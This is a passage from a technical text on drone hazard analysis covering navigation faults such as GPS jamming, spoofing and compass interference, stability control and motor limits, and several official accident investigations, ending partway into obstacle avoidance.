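Some autopilots also have a time limit. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, a satellite glitch that lasts about 7 seconds usually causes the filter to reset its position and velocity to the satellite values. The reset corrects an inertial estimate that has drifted, but it introduces an error if the satellite signal is false. With the gain of 1 per second used earlier, a false jump of 10 metres becomes a command to fly at 10 metres per second, unless a speed limit caps it. PX4's default mode resets similarly when it has no other source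 of position. An alternative mode for places with poor satellite reception avoids resets as long as another position or velocity source, such as a downward camera, is working.

ArduPilot has a further safeguard that can act sooner. It compares the compass, position and velocity innovations with a threshold, and if any two stay above it for a second during autonomous flight, the drone lands by default. A log in ArduPilot's documentation shows this happening near what was probably a powerful radio tower. Raising the threshold lets a drone with a bad compass fly further before it lands, and lowering it can force a landing during a sharp but normal manoeuvre. Landing is also a control action that can be unsafe, because the drone comes down wherever it is, which could be over a road.

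### Lost, reflected and false satellite signals

Most interference is accidental. GPS World's *GPS jamming at UAV expo* cites a European Union sampling project that detected more than 450,000 potentially disruptive signals, of which about 10 per cent were judged intentional. At a drone industry conference in San Diego in 2024, specialists traced a strong interfering signal to a film crew's wireless microphone.

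Deliberate jamming has since become a problem for civil drones near conflict zones. In June 2025, tv3.lt's *Rusai ruošiasi „Zapad“ ir blokuoja GPS* reported that dozens of drones had gone missing or crashed along the coast of Lithuania, which borders the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. Lifeguards in the resort of Palanga stopped using a drone that had helped them save 15 people the previous summer, because they feared it would fall on someone. The reports of losses come mostly from owners, so they can't show how often drones are lost. Some drones also fell after their operators became confused.

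According to diena.lt's *Kaliningrado GPS slopinimas kelia chaosą*, published in July 2025, the regulator was recording about 350 disruptions to aircraft navigation and 600 misleading signals a week. Interference at low altitude was new that year. One drone operator was again receiving signals from all 31 satellites at 60 metres but expected to lose some above 80. A drone can therefore pass its satellite check on the ground and then lose its position during the climb.

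Counter-drone measures can also endanger lawful drones. sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026) describes a "dramatic increase" in jamming by British military and police units, mainly because of work on counter-drone equipment. Crewed aircraft face the same hazard. WBUR's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) describes a medical evacuation plane that crashed at night in New Mexico after a military exercise knocked out its GPS.

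When a drone loses all satellite signals, it can usually still hold its height and attitude, but it drifts with the wind unless a camera or a pilot controls its position, and it cannot be relied on to fly home. ZDNet's *Cheap GPS jammers a major threat to drones* reports that jamming brought down 46 drones at a light show in Hong Kong in 2018, although they had a return-home function. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident DJI Mavic 3 Enterprise Cine Unregistered, Sunday 16 June 2024* records an injury after an ordinary loss of reception. A drone filming inside a building lost its GPS position, hit a wall and fell on a film extra, who had minor injuries.

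Reflections are harder to detect because the receiver still has a signal. A signal that bounces off a building travels further than a direct one, so the receiver overestimates its distance from that satellite. If this makes a drone inspecting a glass tower appear 4 metres further from the wall than it is, navigation commands it towards the wall. The rejection test catches a sudden error of that size if the prediction is accurate enough, but it may miss one that builds up gradually as the drone moves along the building.

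An attacker can produce such a gradual error deliberately by transmitting false satellite signals, which is called spoofing. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) tested spoofing on PX4 in simulation and reported that when the false position moved away gradually, the test ratio stayed below 1 and the filter kept using the readings. Each false reading was close to a prediction that earlier false readings had already shifted.

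A monitor that checks a series of innovations can do better than one that tests each reading separately, because a steady pull in one direction differs from random noise. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) tried this on data from simulated ArduPilot drones. The false position drifted at 2 to 20 centimetres per second, and the monitor caught all 20 attacks at every speed tested. At 5 centimetres per second, a drone would be only 3 metres off after a minute. The monitor ran on recorded data, and its threshold allowed a false alarm in about 5 per cent of runs without an attack. If every alarm forced a landing, that rate would cause many needless landings across a delivery fleet.

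Cryptographic signatures would let a receiver check where a signal came from. But *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) found that authenticated signals were still largely unavailable to civilian operators. It also cited spoofing that disrupted US Customs and Border Protection drones near the Mexican border.

### Compass interference

Navigation calculates its corrections in north and east, but the drone can only tilt relative to its own nose, so the autopilot uses the heading to convert each correction into a tilt. If the heading is wrong by 30 degrees, every correction points 30 degrees off, and the drone curves towards its target. A heading error of more than 90 degrees can start a flyaway, because each correction pushes the drone further from its target, which increases the position error and therefore the next correction.

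PX4 can run several filters at once to guard against a bad compass. With two compasses and two sets of inertial sensors, it can run four filters, one for each combination, and select the one whose data are most consistent. This works well when one compass is faulty, but a steel roof or a power cable can distort both readings. PX4 also has a backup that estimates heading without the compass, from the accelerometers and satellite velocity. The backup needs satellite reception and some horizontal movement, so a drone may have to start moving before the software can estimate its heading.

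Two official accident investigations show what happens when such safeguards are missing or do not help. In the first accident, on 13 December 2019, a DJI M600 Pro was starting an automated survey of a construction site in Wallsend, north-east England. The six-rotor drone, which weighed 12.8 kilograms, stopped climbing about 65 feet above the ground and displayed a GPS-compass error. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) published its findings in *DJI M600 Pro* (2020).

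The drone's compass heading no longer matched the heading derived from GPS. The manufacturer blamed interference with the compass, but nobody found the source. The software switched to ATTI mode, which holds height and attitude but not position, and the drone drifted away at about 13 knots, the speed of the wind. The pilot pressed the return-home button several times, but it had no effect because returning home also needed the compass. The drone disappeared behind trees within about ten seconds. It hit the roof of a house 75 seconds after the error began and fell into the garden. Nobody was there, but the AAIB calculated that a person underneath could have died even in a hard hat.

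The radio link worked throughout, and the drone would have responded to the joysticks. Neither the pilot nor the observer, also a pilot, used them. Both had trained in ATTI mode in 2018 but had not practised emergencies since, and their daily work was mostly automated. The unsafe control action was therefore the failure to steer a drone that needed manual control. The AAIB recommended requiring commercial operators to practise for emergencies routinely. The drone also carried three GPS antennas, but these did not protect it against a bad compass.

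The second accident happened in Sydney's Darling Harbour on 15 January 2021. In *Loss of control and collision with terrain involving DJI Inspire 2* (2022), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that the compass worked normally at take-off. About a second later, strong magnetic interference began to corrupt its readings, and the inertial measurements became unstable soon afterwards. Eight seconds into the flight, the drone pitched 24 degrees nose-down and accelerated to its maximum speed of 94 kilometres per hour. It shattered a hotel window about 330 metres from its take-off point, and flying glass slightly injured a guest.

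This pilot did use the joysticks, and the drone received the commands but did not respond. According to the manufacturer, the pilot could have regained control in the drone's manual mode, which does not use the compass. But the software switched to that mode automatically only if the compass suffered interference and the vision system was unavailable. The vision system was working, so the switch never happened. The automatic return-home function did not help because it started only when the drone lost the controller's signal, which it had not, and because it needed a working compass.

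At Wallsend, the pilots did not take control when the software handed it over, while in Sydney the pilot tried to take control but the software remained in an automated mode. An automatic switch to manual flight would have addressed the Sydney accident but not the Wallsend one. A good requirement would have to cover the switch, a clear message that return-home is unavailable, and practice in flying without it. In a 2021 accident in Rugby, the AAIB found that magnetic interference had again prevented a drone from responding to a return-home command.

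### Altitude above what?

A drone's altitude may be its height above sea level, above the take-off point or above the ground directly below, and these are easy to mix up. At Wallsend, the height controller worked as intended and kept the drone at an almost constant 100 feet above sea level, but the ground rose underneath it until a roof was in the drone's path.

Suppose a planner sets a route 30 metres above the take-off point, and the ground ahead rises by 25 metres. An 8-metre house on that ground would reach 3 metres above the route. The unsafe control action is holding the same altitude for too long as the terrain rises. The usual safeguard is a terrain map or a downward rangefinder, but maps leave out new buildings and rangefinders have limited range. According to PX4, rangefinder readings over trees can be very noisy.

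The sensors also introduce inconsistencies. Near sea level, a barometer reads about 8 metres too high for each hectopascal that air pressure falls, so a change in the weather during a long flight can cause a significant error. PX4 normally corrects this drift with satellite height, whereas ROScopter discards satellite height. Either choice can be reasonable, depending on the receiver. Satellite systems also measure height from the surface of a mathematical model of the Earth, which in Britain is about 50 metres from mean sea level, so software that confuses the two reference levels can plan a route that runs into the ground.

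Switching height references during a flight can also cause altitude errors. PX4 can use the rangefinder at low speed and low altitude, where propeller wash disturbs the barometer. If the rangefinder is the main reference, the other height sources gradually adjust to match it. Over uneven ground, this shifts the drone's estimate of its absolute altitude, and a later command to fly at a fixed altitude can take it too high or too low. PX4 therefore recommends satellite height as the main reference for missions that depend on absolute altitude. A wrong height can also cause the software to register a landing while the drone is still in the air.

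### Routes, fences and the way home

Even a perfect position estimate does not correct a wrong route. Navigation follows the waypoints in order and moves to the next when the drone is close enough to the current one. It does not detect a mistyped coordinate, or a crane that has gone up beside a correct route since the survey.

A geofence is meant to limit the damage. The operator draws a boundary, and the autopilot stops the drone, lands it or sends it home when the estimated position crosses the line. The boundary needs a margin for stopping distance, which is 25 metres for a drone that flies at 10 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The margin also has to cover the position error, which may be 3 metres even when the satellite data pass PX4's checks. A spoofed drone can fly through the fence while its estimated position stays inside. A fence with correct coordinates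 can still omit a no-fly zone added after it was drawn.

The same error can misplace both the route and the fence. On 21 December 2024, drones collided during a 500-drone light show in Orlando, Florida, and one seriously injured a child in the audience. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* says the operator had not sent the file with the final flight paths. The whole show was also rotated by 7 degrees, which brought the fence too close to the audience. A 7-degree rotation moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. The fence setting was also 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1. A fence fixed to surveyed points on the ground, independently of the show file, could have exposed the rotation.

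Drones usually respond to a lost radio link by returning home, so an error in the home point may stay hidden until an emergency. This happened to a 25-kilogram unmanned helicopter in Ballina, Australia, on 27 September 2016. The ATSB reported in *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017) that the pilot had entered two reference points to position a map image in the planning software. One of them had a northern latitude, the software's default, instead of a southern one. The pilot then dragged the home point icon to a position that looked correct on the map, but its coordinates were in the Coral Sea, about 1,200 kilometres to the north.

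For seven minutes this made no difference, because the pilot was flying manually. Then the data link failed and the helicopter flew off towards the Coral Sea. Searchers never found it. The pilot and an observer said they had checked every waypoint, but the operator's checklist did not include the screen that showed the length of the planned route. The manufacturer decided not to change the default hemisphere, because pilots might then check less carefully. A plausibility test that rejected any home point beyond the helicopter's range would have avoided this dilemma. The software had the data for such a test, since the helicopter could fly for an hour at most and had its true starting position from GPS.

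The display can mislead even a careful pilot. After a collision in London in February 2020, the AAIB concluded that the drone had probably not set its home point correctly, although the pilot's screen showed the home point in the right place. Poor GPS and compass data contributed to the loss of control.

Even with the right home point, the return flight can be unsafe. A straight line home may cross a building, and a headwind may drain the battery before the drone arrives. In a 10-metre-per-second wind, a drone that flies at 12 metres per second through the air takes 27 seconds to fly 600 metres downwind, but five minutes to come back. A better safeguard continuously compares the energy needed to return with the energy left, and chooses a closer landing place if necessary. This safeguard depends on the wind estimate and on software that handles the change of plan correctly. In Brixton, London,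 in January 2018, a drone could not hold its position in winds beyond its stated limits. The AAIB found that the position warning and the automatic attempt to return home together triggered a software error, which made the drone start landing away from its home point. It lost its radio link during the descent and hit a tree.

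## Stability control: loss of attitude and thrust

If stability control stops working, the drone can be on its side in under three seconds, whereas a navigation fault can go unnoticed for minutes. The commands to examine in this subsystem are the total thrust, the torques about the drone's three axes, the motor speeds that produce them, and the command to stop the motors altogether.

### Why a multirotor needs constant correction

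The tail of a conventional aeroplane tends to turn it back into the oncoming air after a gust. A multirotor has nothing comparable. Gravity acts through its centre of mass and exerts no torque, and the thrust tilts along with the frame. Only a difference between the rotors can bring the drone level again. Its rotation follows

$$I\dot{\omega} = \tau - \omega\times(I\omega)$$

where $\omega$ is the rate of rotation about the three axes, $I$ the moment of inertia (the resistance to a change in rotation) and $\tau$ the torque from the rotors. The last term links the axes when the drone spins about several at once, and in hover it is negligible. Fuller models add air resistance and the gyroscopic effect of the rotors. The tilt angle appears nowhere in the equation, so a tilted drone has no tendency to right itself.

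A small loss of thrust in one rotor quickly tilts a quadcopter if nothing corrects it. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (Dao, Nguyen and Le, 2026) simulates a 468-gram quadcopter with each rotor 22.5 centimetres from the centre. Each rotor provides 1.15 newtons in hover. If one produced 1 per cent less, the drone would start to rotate, accelerating at 0.53 radians per second squared. Without correction, it would be tilted by 15 degrees after one second and by 61 degrees after two, with less than half its thrust then acting upward.

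### From error to torque to motor speed

The autopilot levels the drone, which has no tendency to level out on its own. PX4's *Multicopter PID Tuning Guide* describes the rate loop as three independent PID controllers, one each for roll, pitch and yaw. They use the same law as the velocity loop, but their error is the difference between the commanded and measured rotation rates, and their output is a torque. The derivative term damps the motion, and the integral term removes persistent errors, such as those caused by a weak rotor.

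Dao and colleagues use a simpler law for attitude, without an integral. Near hover, with ideal motors, their gains make the tilt angle $\theta$ obey

$$\ddot{\theta} = -64\,\theta - 16\,\dot{\theta}$$

A tilt of 10 degrees then shrinks to less than 1 degree in half a second, without overshooting. The weak rotor makes the drone lean by about half a degree instead of tipping it over. An integral term would remove that lean.

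The mixer has to turn these torques into motor speeds. For a quadcopter with its rotors at the front, right, rear and left, thrust and torque depend on the four rotor thrusts $f_1$ to $f_4$, in that order:

$$\begin{bmatrix}T\\ \tau_{roll}\\ \tau_{pitch}\\ \tau_{yaw}\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1&1&1&1\\0&-l&0&l\\-l&0&l&0\\-c&c&-c&c\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}f_1\\f_2\\f_3\\f_4\end{bmatrix}$$

Here $l$ is the length of an arm and $c$ the yaw torque that a rotor produces per newton of thrust. The mixer inverts the matrix to find what each rotor must do. For the left rotor the answer is

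$$f_4 = \frac{T}{4} + \frac{\tau_{roll}}{2l} + \frac{\tau_{yaw}}{4c}$$

A rotor's thrust $f$ is proportional to the square of its speed, so the speed needed for a given thrust is $\sqrt{f/k}$, where $k$ is a constant of the propeller. Rolling the simulated drone to the right with a torque of 0.1 newton metres requires the left rotor to speed up from 621 to 678 radians per second and the right one to slow to 557.

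Yaw torque is much harder to produce because it comes only from the drag of the spinning blades, and $c$ is 3.8 centimetres, compared with 22.5 centimetres for $l$. A roll torque of 0.1 newton metres requires a thrust change of 0.22 newtons on each of two rotors, while the same yaw torque requires 0.65 newtons on each of the four.

### Motors that fail and motors at their limit

When a motor fails, the drone cannot carry out even a safe command properly. *Qualitative Failure Analysis for a Small Quadrotor Unmanned Aircraft System* (Olson and Atkins, 2013) tabulates failures from more than 1,000 indoor flights by a student team at the University of Michigan. Motors seized in 1.2 per cent of flights, but only momentarily at start-up, and the drone flipped over on the ground. The listed causes include a faulty start-up sequence, an overheated speed controller and debris. Fibres from the safety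 ropes could get into a motor, melt and jam it.

Olson and Atkins expected a motor failure in flight to cause a loss of control almost every time. They suggested measuring motor speeds so that the drone could switch off its other propellers before the blades hurt anybody. That is sensible if the drone is certain to crash, but later work has made a crash less certain. Switching off the remaining motors would be an unsafe control action on a drone that could have stayed in the air.

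A healthy motor can also fail to produce the commanded thrust because it is already at maximum speed. Dao and colleagues tested this by lowering the maximum rotor speed until full thrust was 1.10 times the drone's weight. Each rotor could then add only 0.11 newtons to its hovering thrust. Countering a gust might require a roll torque of 0.2 newton metres, for which the left rotor must produce 0.89 newtons more than the right. The mixer cannot provide this and also keep the drone at the same height and heading. The table shows three possible compromises, calculated from the figures for this drone.

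| What the mixer does | Roll torque | Thrust, as a share of weight | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts off each rotor's command at its limit | 0.125 N m | 93% | drifts |
| Lowers all four rotors together | 0.2 N m | 71% | holds |
| Keeps the roll torque and gives up yaw | 0.2 N m | 90% | turns |

The first method is the simplest and the most dangerous, since the drone gets less than two-thirds of the torque it needs to stay level. *Physical Interaction and Manipulation of the Environment using Aerial Robots* (2022) warns that such a mismatch can make a multirotor unstable and, in the worst case, crash it. Designers therefore tend to rank tilt, thrust and yaw by priority. The method in *Fault Tolerant Control of Multirotor UAV for Piloted Outdoor Flights* (2020) cuts yaw first and tilt last. *On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot* (2016) describes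 a drone that needs as much thrust as possible for its experiments but still puts roll and pitch before thrust, with yaw last. Losing a tenth of the lift for a second could cause a hard landing at 1 metre, though it matters little at 50 metres.

A sudden jump in the position commanded by navigation can also be an unsafe control action, even if the new position is safe. Dao and colleagues moved the target position 2.9 metres instantly and flew eight versions of a predictive controller, which repeatedly plans the next half-second of flight. With the reduced thrust, seven of the eight flights ended in a loss of control. With normal thrust, 2.6 times the weight, four did. When the target covered the same distance over four seconds, all 16 flights succeeded. Each version flew only once per condition, so the exact counts mean little, but *On executing aggressive quadrotor attitude tracking maneuvers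 under actuator constraints* (2018) likewise notes that motors rarely reach their limits when position changes are smooth.

Limits also cause integral wind-up. An overloaded drone might stay half a metre below its target height for four seconds with its motors at full power, while the integral of the error grows to 2 metre-seconds. With the vertical gain of 1 that Dao and colleagues use, the controller then commands an extra 2 metres per second squared of upward acceleration. If the drone drops its load, it shoots upwards and has to spend four seconds half a metre too high before the integral returns to zero. Wind-up can also occur in the attitude loop while a drone stands on a slope before take-off. The drone cannot level itself, so the integral grows and the drone lurches sideways as it leaves the ground.

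The remedy for integral windup is to stop accumulating error when the motors reach their limits. The PID controller in Dao and colleagues' simulation freezes the integral if the previous command hit a limit. PX4 code quoted by the engineer Nick Rotella stops the integral only when the error would push the command further past the limit, so an error in the other direction can still reduce the integral.

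### Delay, vibration and changes of payload

A correction that arrives late can feed the oscillation it was meant to stop. How late is too late depends on the loop's crossover frequency, at which an oscillation passes once around the loop without growing or shrinking. The phase margin is the additional lag, as an angle, that the loop can tolerate at that frequency before its corrections reinforce the error. A pure delay uses up an angle equal to the crossover frequency times the delay. For a delay of 20 milliseconds and a crossover of 20 radians per second, that is

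$$20 \times 0.020 = 0.4\ \text{rad} \approx 23^\circ$$

A loop that started with a comfortable margin of 45 degrees would have 22 left, and a delay of 39 milliseconds would use up all of it. Faster loops are more sensitive to delay. PX4's *Filter Tuning* says that even one millisecond can have a significant effect, which is plausible because at a crossover of 100 radians per second, a delay that long removes almost 6 degrees of margin.

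PX4 defines the control delay as the time between a disturbance to the drone and the motors' reaction. It lists soft frames, soft sensor mountings, filters and the software itself among the causes. The motors then need time to change speed. In Dao and colleagues' model, this lag has a time constant of 30 milliseconds, which adds another 31 degrees of phase lag at 20 radians per second.

Average delay can be a poor guide to safety. Dao and colleagues measured how long their predictive controllers took to compute each command on a desktop computer, then replayed those times in the simulation of the sudden jump. Commands were due every 20 milliseconds and usually took about 2 to compute, but a few took 100 or more, and the drone had to keep flying on the previous command. Of four flights that had succeeded without delays, three ended in loss of control. In one of the three, only 13 of 178 commands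 were late, but the drone was in the middle of its manoeuvre. On a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, all four flights failed.

The fix was to limit the computation to 100 steps and switch to a simpler control law if it had not finished. No command was late after that, and all 12 repeat flights succeeded. A PID controller needs far less computation, so its commands are less likely to be late, although a busy flight computer could still delay them. A hazard analysis therefore needs the longest command delay during a manoeuvre.

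Designers have to accept some delay because of vibration. The rotors of the simulated drone turn 99 times a second in hover, and a slightly unbalanced one shakes the gyroscope at that rate. The derivative term multiplies the vibration by its frequency, so a vibration of only 0.01 radians per second looks like an angular acceleration of 6 radians per second squared, more than ten times the effect of the weak rotor. The motors speed up and slow down needlessly in response, and they can overheat.

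A low-pass filter removes fast vibration but delays the signal. With a cut-off at 30 hertz, it adds about 6 degrees of phase lag at 20 radians per second. ArduPilot's *Managing Gyro Noise with the Dynamic Harmonic Notch Filters* describes a filter that removes a narrow band around the motors' frequency, so the low-pass filter can have a higher cut-off and cause less lag. Vibration can also affect software outside the rate loop and has caused it to register a landing in mid-air.

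Gains that suit one payload may be wrong for another. If a parcel doubles the drone's moment of inertia, the same torque produces half the angular acceleration, so the drone responds sluggishly and overshoots a little. Losing a payload can be more dangerous. If an engineer tunes the simulated drone with a heavy parcel on board, and dropping the parcel halves the moment of inertia, the crossover frequency rises from about 16 to 32 radians per second. A delay of 20 milliseconds then adds 37 degrees of phase lag instead of 19, and the drone could begin to oscillate seconds after dropping the parcel.

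Engineers usually find gains by trial and error. PX4 recommends raising them by 20 to 30 per cent at a time, then by 5 to 10 per cent, because excessive gains can cause dangerous oscillations. Its *Multicopter PID Tuning Guide (Manual/Basic)* notes that relatively small hardware changes, such as a different motor, can call for new gains. Automatic tuning works around hovering thrust, but according to the *Multicopter PID Tuning Guide (Manual/Advanced)*, some drones that are stable there oscillate at higher thrust, which a test flight without the parcel would not reveal.

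### A gust beyond the autopilot's reach: Aquila

An aircraft can meet a gust that even a well-tuned autopilot has no means of countering. This happened to Aquila, a solar-powered aircraft weighing up to 425 kilograms that Facebook built to provide internet access from high altitude. As a fixed-wing aircraft, it did not need the constant balancing that a multirotor does, but its autopilot also had to choose which demand to give up when it could not meet them all.

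Aquila made its first full-scale flight near Yuma, Arizona, on 28 June 2016. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2016), a practice landing at altitude went well, but the crew noticed the wind had risen above the intended test limit of 7 knots. About half an hour later they commanded the real landing, in winds of 12 to 18 knots at the aircraft's height. Shortly before touchdown, a gust lifted Aquila above its planned approach path.

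The autopilot lowered the nose to get back to the path, and the airspeed rose from the normal 24 knots to 28. Aerodynamic loads grow with the square of speed, so they rose by about 36 per cent. As Aquila neared the path again, the autopilot raised the control surfaces on the wing. The higher speed and the raised surfaces together pushed the outer wing down harder than it could withstand. The right wing failed 20 feet above the ground, but nobody was hurt.

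The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Aquila accident as a structural failure after gusts beyond the autopilot's capabilities took the aircraft past its airspeed limits. Too little drag contributed, because the engines were already near idle and the inboard propellers were in their highest-drag setting, so the autopilot could not descend steeply without speeding up. Facebook's *Reviewing Aquila's first full-scale test flight* added that the autopilot had given the flight path too much priority over airspeed.

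Facebook planned to add an airbrake or spoiler and to give the airspeed limit priority, even if that meant a less accurate landing or a second attempt. The airbrake or spoiler would give the autopilot more control authority, and the new priority would determine what it does when that authority runs out. An analyst could have found the conflict between following the path and respecting the airspeed limit before the flight by asking when "follow the path" becomes an unsafe command. The probable cause does not include the crew's decision to land in wind above the limit, but an automatic check of the wind against that limit would have been another safeguard.

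### The parachute that came off: Matternet

A flight termination system is a last resort for a drone that has lost control. On the Matternet M2, a quadcopter that carried medical samples in Switzerland, the system released a parachute and stopped all four motors. On 9 May 2019, an M2 was returning empty to a hospital in Zurich after delivering blood samples. About a minute after take-off, the system activated on its own, the parachute came off, and the drone fell from about 100 metres into a wood where a group of young children was playing. Two kindergarten teachers saw it hit the ground about 50 metres away, but nobody was injured.

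The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report No. 2390* (2023) reconstructs the flight from the drone's memory card. At 12.5 metres per second, all three inertial measurement units, which contain the accelerometers and gyroscopes, began to record strong vibration. The drone pitched back and forth past its 20-degree limit. Two seconds later, the third unit's readings began to differ sharply from those of the other two.

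The autopilot ran a modified version of ArduPilot from 2017, which could compare only two state estimates at a time. Matternet had set it to use the first and third units, a reasonable choice because those two had agreed in test flights that January while the second had differed. But with two estimates, the software could detect a disagreement but not identify which was wrong. After growing for 22 seconds, the difference passed a threshold and triggered the parachute. The person supervising the flight could not see the vibration on the display and had no reason to intervene.

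The parachute failure was purely mechanical, occurring when the jolt of opening cut the cord, which ran around a sharp-edged part of the frame. The motors had stopped by design, so nothing slowed the fall. The drone's warning buzzer was too quiet for people nearby to hear.

The Board attributed the automatic trigger to vibration of unknown origin and to software that could not handle it. It considered a bird strike or earlier propeller damage the most likely source of the vibration, and it ruled out wind and overload. A later version of the software could compare three estimates and isolate a bad one. The maker of the flight controller had recommended that setting a week before the accident, but it did so in an internet forum and at first only for a batch of controllers that did not include this one.

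The decision to stop the motors matters as much as the cord. In January 2019 a nearly identical drone had triggered its parachute after losing its satellite signal, although its attitude was stable and it could in principle have landed under power. The Board recommended that the drone try a controlled end to the flight before using the parachute. In STPA terms, stopping the motors is an unsafe control action when the drone can still fly. Even with an intact parachute, the empty drone would have landed with about 118 joules of energy, well above the 80 joules that many authorities treat as the threshold for fatal injury.

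Matternet removed the sharp edge, added a second cord and a louder siren, and lowered the top speed. It also switched to the two inertial units that are cushioned against vibration, with the third as a backup. Cushioning should make a false alarm less likely, but two units in similar mountings may make the same error.

The Board also recommended designs with more rotors. Assuming one failure per 1,600 hours for each motor and propeller, it estimated a total failure every 400 hours for a quadcopter and every 85,000 hours for a six-rotor drone. The second figure counts every pair of rotors twice, so the same assumptions give about 171,000 hours. The Board also assumed that failures are independent, but a bird strike or a bad batch of speed controllers could make several rotors fail together. More rotors would not have stopped this drone from releasing its parachute because of conflicting sensor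 readings.

### Flying on after a rotor fails

Several research groups have shown that a quadcopter can stay in the air after one propulsion unit fails if it gives up control of its heading. The Swiss investigators wrote that a quadcopter such as the M2 inevitably crashes or needs its parachute after such a failure, which is right for ordinary control software.

If the front rotor stops, the rear one has to slow almost to a standstill, or it would tip the drone over. The left and right rotors then carry nearly all the weight, so the drone needs a maximum thrust of more than twice its weight. Those two rotors turn in the same direction, and their drag spins the frame the other way, faster and faster until air resistance balances the torque. The controller then has to steer the drone while it spins almost twice a second.

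*Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines failure detection, control and route planning on a 1.15-kilogram quadcopter. The software detects failures in three ways. It registers a stopped motor when the ratio of measured to commanded speed falls to 0.2. A motor that has lost its propeller keeps spinning, so the software calculates how the drone should accelerate and works out which rotor's thrust is missing. During take-off there is no time for this, so the software treats any marked sideways or angular acceleration as a failure.

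A predictive controller then sets the failed motor's limit to zero and ignores yaw errors. The route planner lowers its acceleration limit on the cautious assumption that the opposite rotor has also failed. Laser scanning replaces cameras because their images would blur. Four small plates on the landing gear slow the spin.

In simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared their system with one that combined an earlier detection method with the same kind of predictive controller. Each group had 20 flights.

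| Failure | Detection time, Zhou and colleagues | Detection time, earlier method | Flights saved, Zhou and colleagues | Flights saved, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller, hovering | 0.105 s | 0.216 s | 100% | 100% |
| Motor, hovering | 0.032 s | 0.207 s | 100% | 100% |
| Propeller, at 2 m/s | 0.184 s | 0.253 s | 90% | 60% |
| Motor, at 2 m/s | 0.028 s | 0.225 s | 100% | 70% |

Detection speed did not affect whether the drone survived a failure in hover, but it did when the drone was moving. During take-off, which was harder still, the new system detected the failure in 0.02 seconds and the drone climbed away. The earlier method crashed, as did the controller from *Uniform Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter*, which does not use failure detection.

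The real flights were gentler. In one, an experimenter jammed a propeller with a wooden stick while the drone hovered at 1 metre. The software detected the failure within 27 milliseconds, and the drone sank to 45 centimetres before climbing back. With one propeller removed, it later flew through a forest it had no map of at 0.8 metres per second, passing through a gap less than a metre wide. It deviated from the planned path by about 9 centimetres on average.

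This is strong evidence that a quadcopter can survive the loss of a rotor. It does not apply directly to delivery drones, which may not have twice the thrust they need when loaded. Zhou and colleagues also leave out strong wind and the loss of two rotors. As NASA's rotor-shutdown flights showed, a test in hover is weak evidence of how a drone will behave in the rest of a mission. False alarms are another concern, because the detector can switch off a healthy motor. None occurred in these simulations, but a fleet makes many more flights than were simulated.

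### What a stability proof covers

Engineers can prove some things about stability that no number of test flights could show. For example, the phase margin guarantees that the loop in the delay example stays stable with any extra delay below 39 milliseconds. This guarantee applies to the model, which typically describes small movements around hover, with a known moment of inertia and motors well within their limits. The model does not cover wind-up, a dropped parcel or a motor at full speed.

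*Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (Al Lawati and Akhtar, 2026) proves that a quadcopter with one dead rotor returns to its path if it starts close enough, and stays on the path if it starts there with a suitable attitude and velocity. In simulation, a 3-kilogram drone kept to a circle with a 5-metre radius after losing a rotor.

The proof assumes that the drone detects the failure reliably and switches controllers instantly. It also sets no upper limit on thrust. Zhou and colleagues' drone took 27 milliseconds to detect its jammed motor and sank 55 centimetres, so a real drone would probably have left its path before the guarantee began to apply. An analyst can turn these assumptions into requirements, such as a maximum detection time and a minimum thrust for the heaviest payload, and test whether the drone meets them.

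Dao and colleagues give an example of a proof whose conditions fail in use. One of their controllers pushes back with a fixed strength $\kappa$ whenever the error $s$, a combination of position and velocity errors, leaves a narrow band. If $d$ is the disturbance, then in the ideal case

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{s^2}{2}\right) \le -(\kappa-|d|)\,|s|$$

The error is guaranteed to shrink as long as $\kappa$ is larger than the disturbance. With the original gains, $\kappa$ was 1.2 m/s² horizontally. But the simulated push of 0.7 newtons accelerates a drone of this mass at 1.5 m/s², so the guarantee did not hold while the push lasted. Dao and colleagues say the argument does not prove stability for the complete drone, with its motor lag, limited thrust and uncertain mass.

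The controller completed all 50 flights in the first set of tests, in which the drone's mass, inertia and thrust varied at random. It lost control twice in 50 new flights under the same kind of conditions. The first result did not rule out such failures, because 50 flights without a failure are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 7 per cent.

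## Obstacle avoidance: late, missing and misdirected manoeuvres

A drone with an accurate position, a stable attitude and a correct route can still hit an obstacle that is missing from its map. The obstacle avoidance subsystem has to detect the obstacle and change the drone's course in time. Its control action, "avoid", may mean braking, swerving, climbing, descending or waiting. The subsystem may have to act only once in many flights, so a fault in it can stay hidden much longer than one in stability control.

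### From sensor to manoeuvre

PX4-Avoidance, an open-source add-on to the PX4 autopilot, avoids obstacles through a typical series of steps, which Shrinah and Eder (2025) describe in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*. A stereo camera takes two images of the scene from slightly different places. Software uses the differences between them to produce a point cloud, a set of points in space where it has detected a surface. Every 100 milliseconds, a planner builds a tree of short paths that avoid those points, picks one and converts it into waypoints for the flight controller. The system can miss an obstacle at any of these steps.

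The stereo camera measures distance from the disparity $\delta$, the number of pixels by which an object shifts between the two images:

$$z = \frac{fB}{\delta}$$

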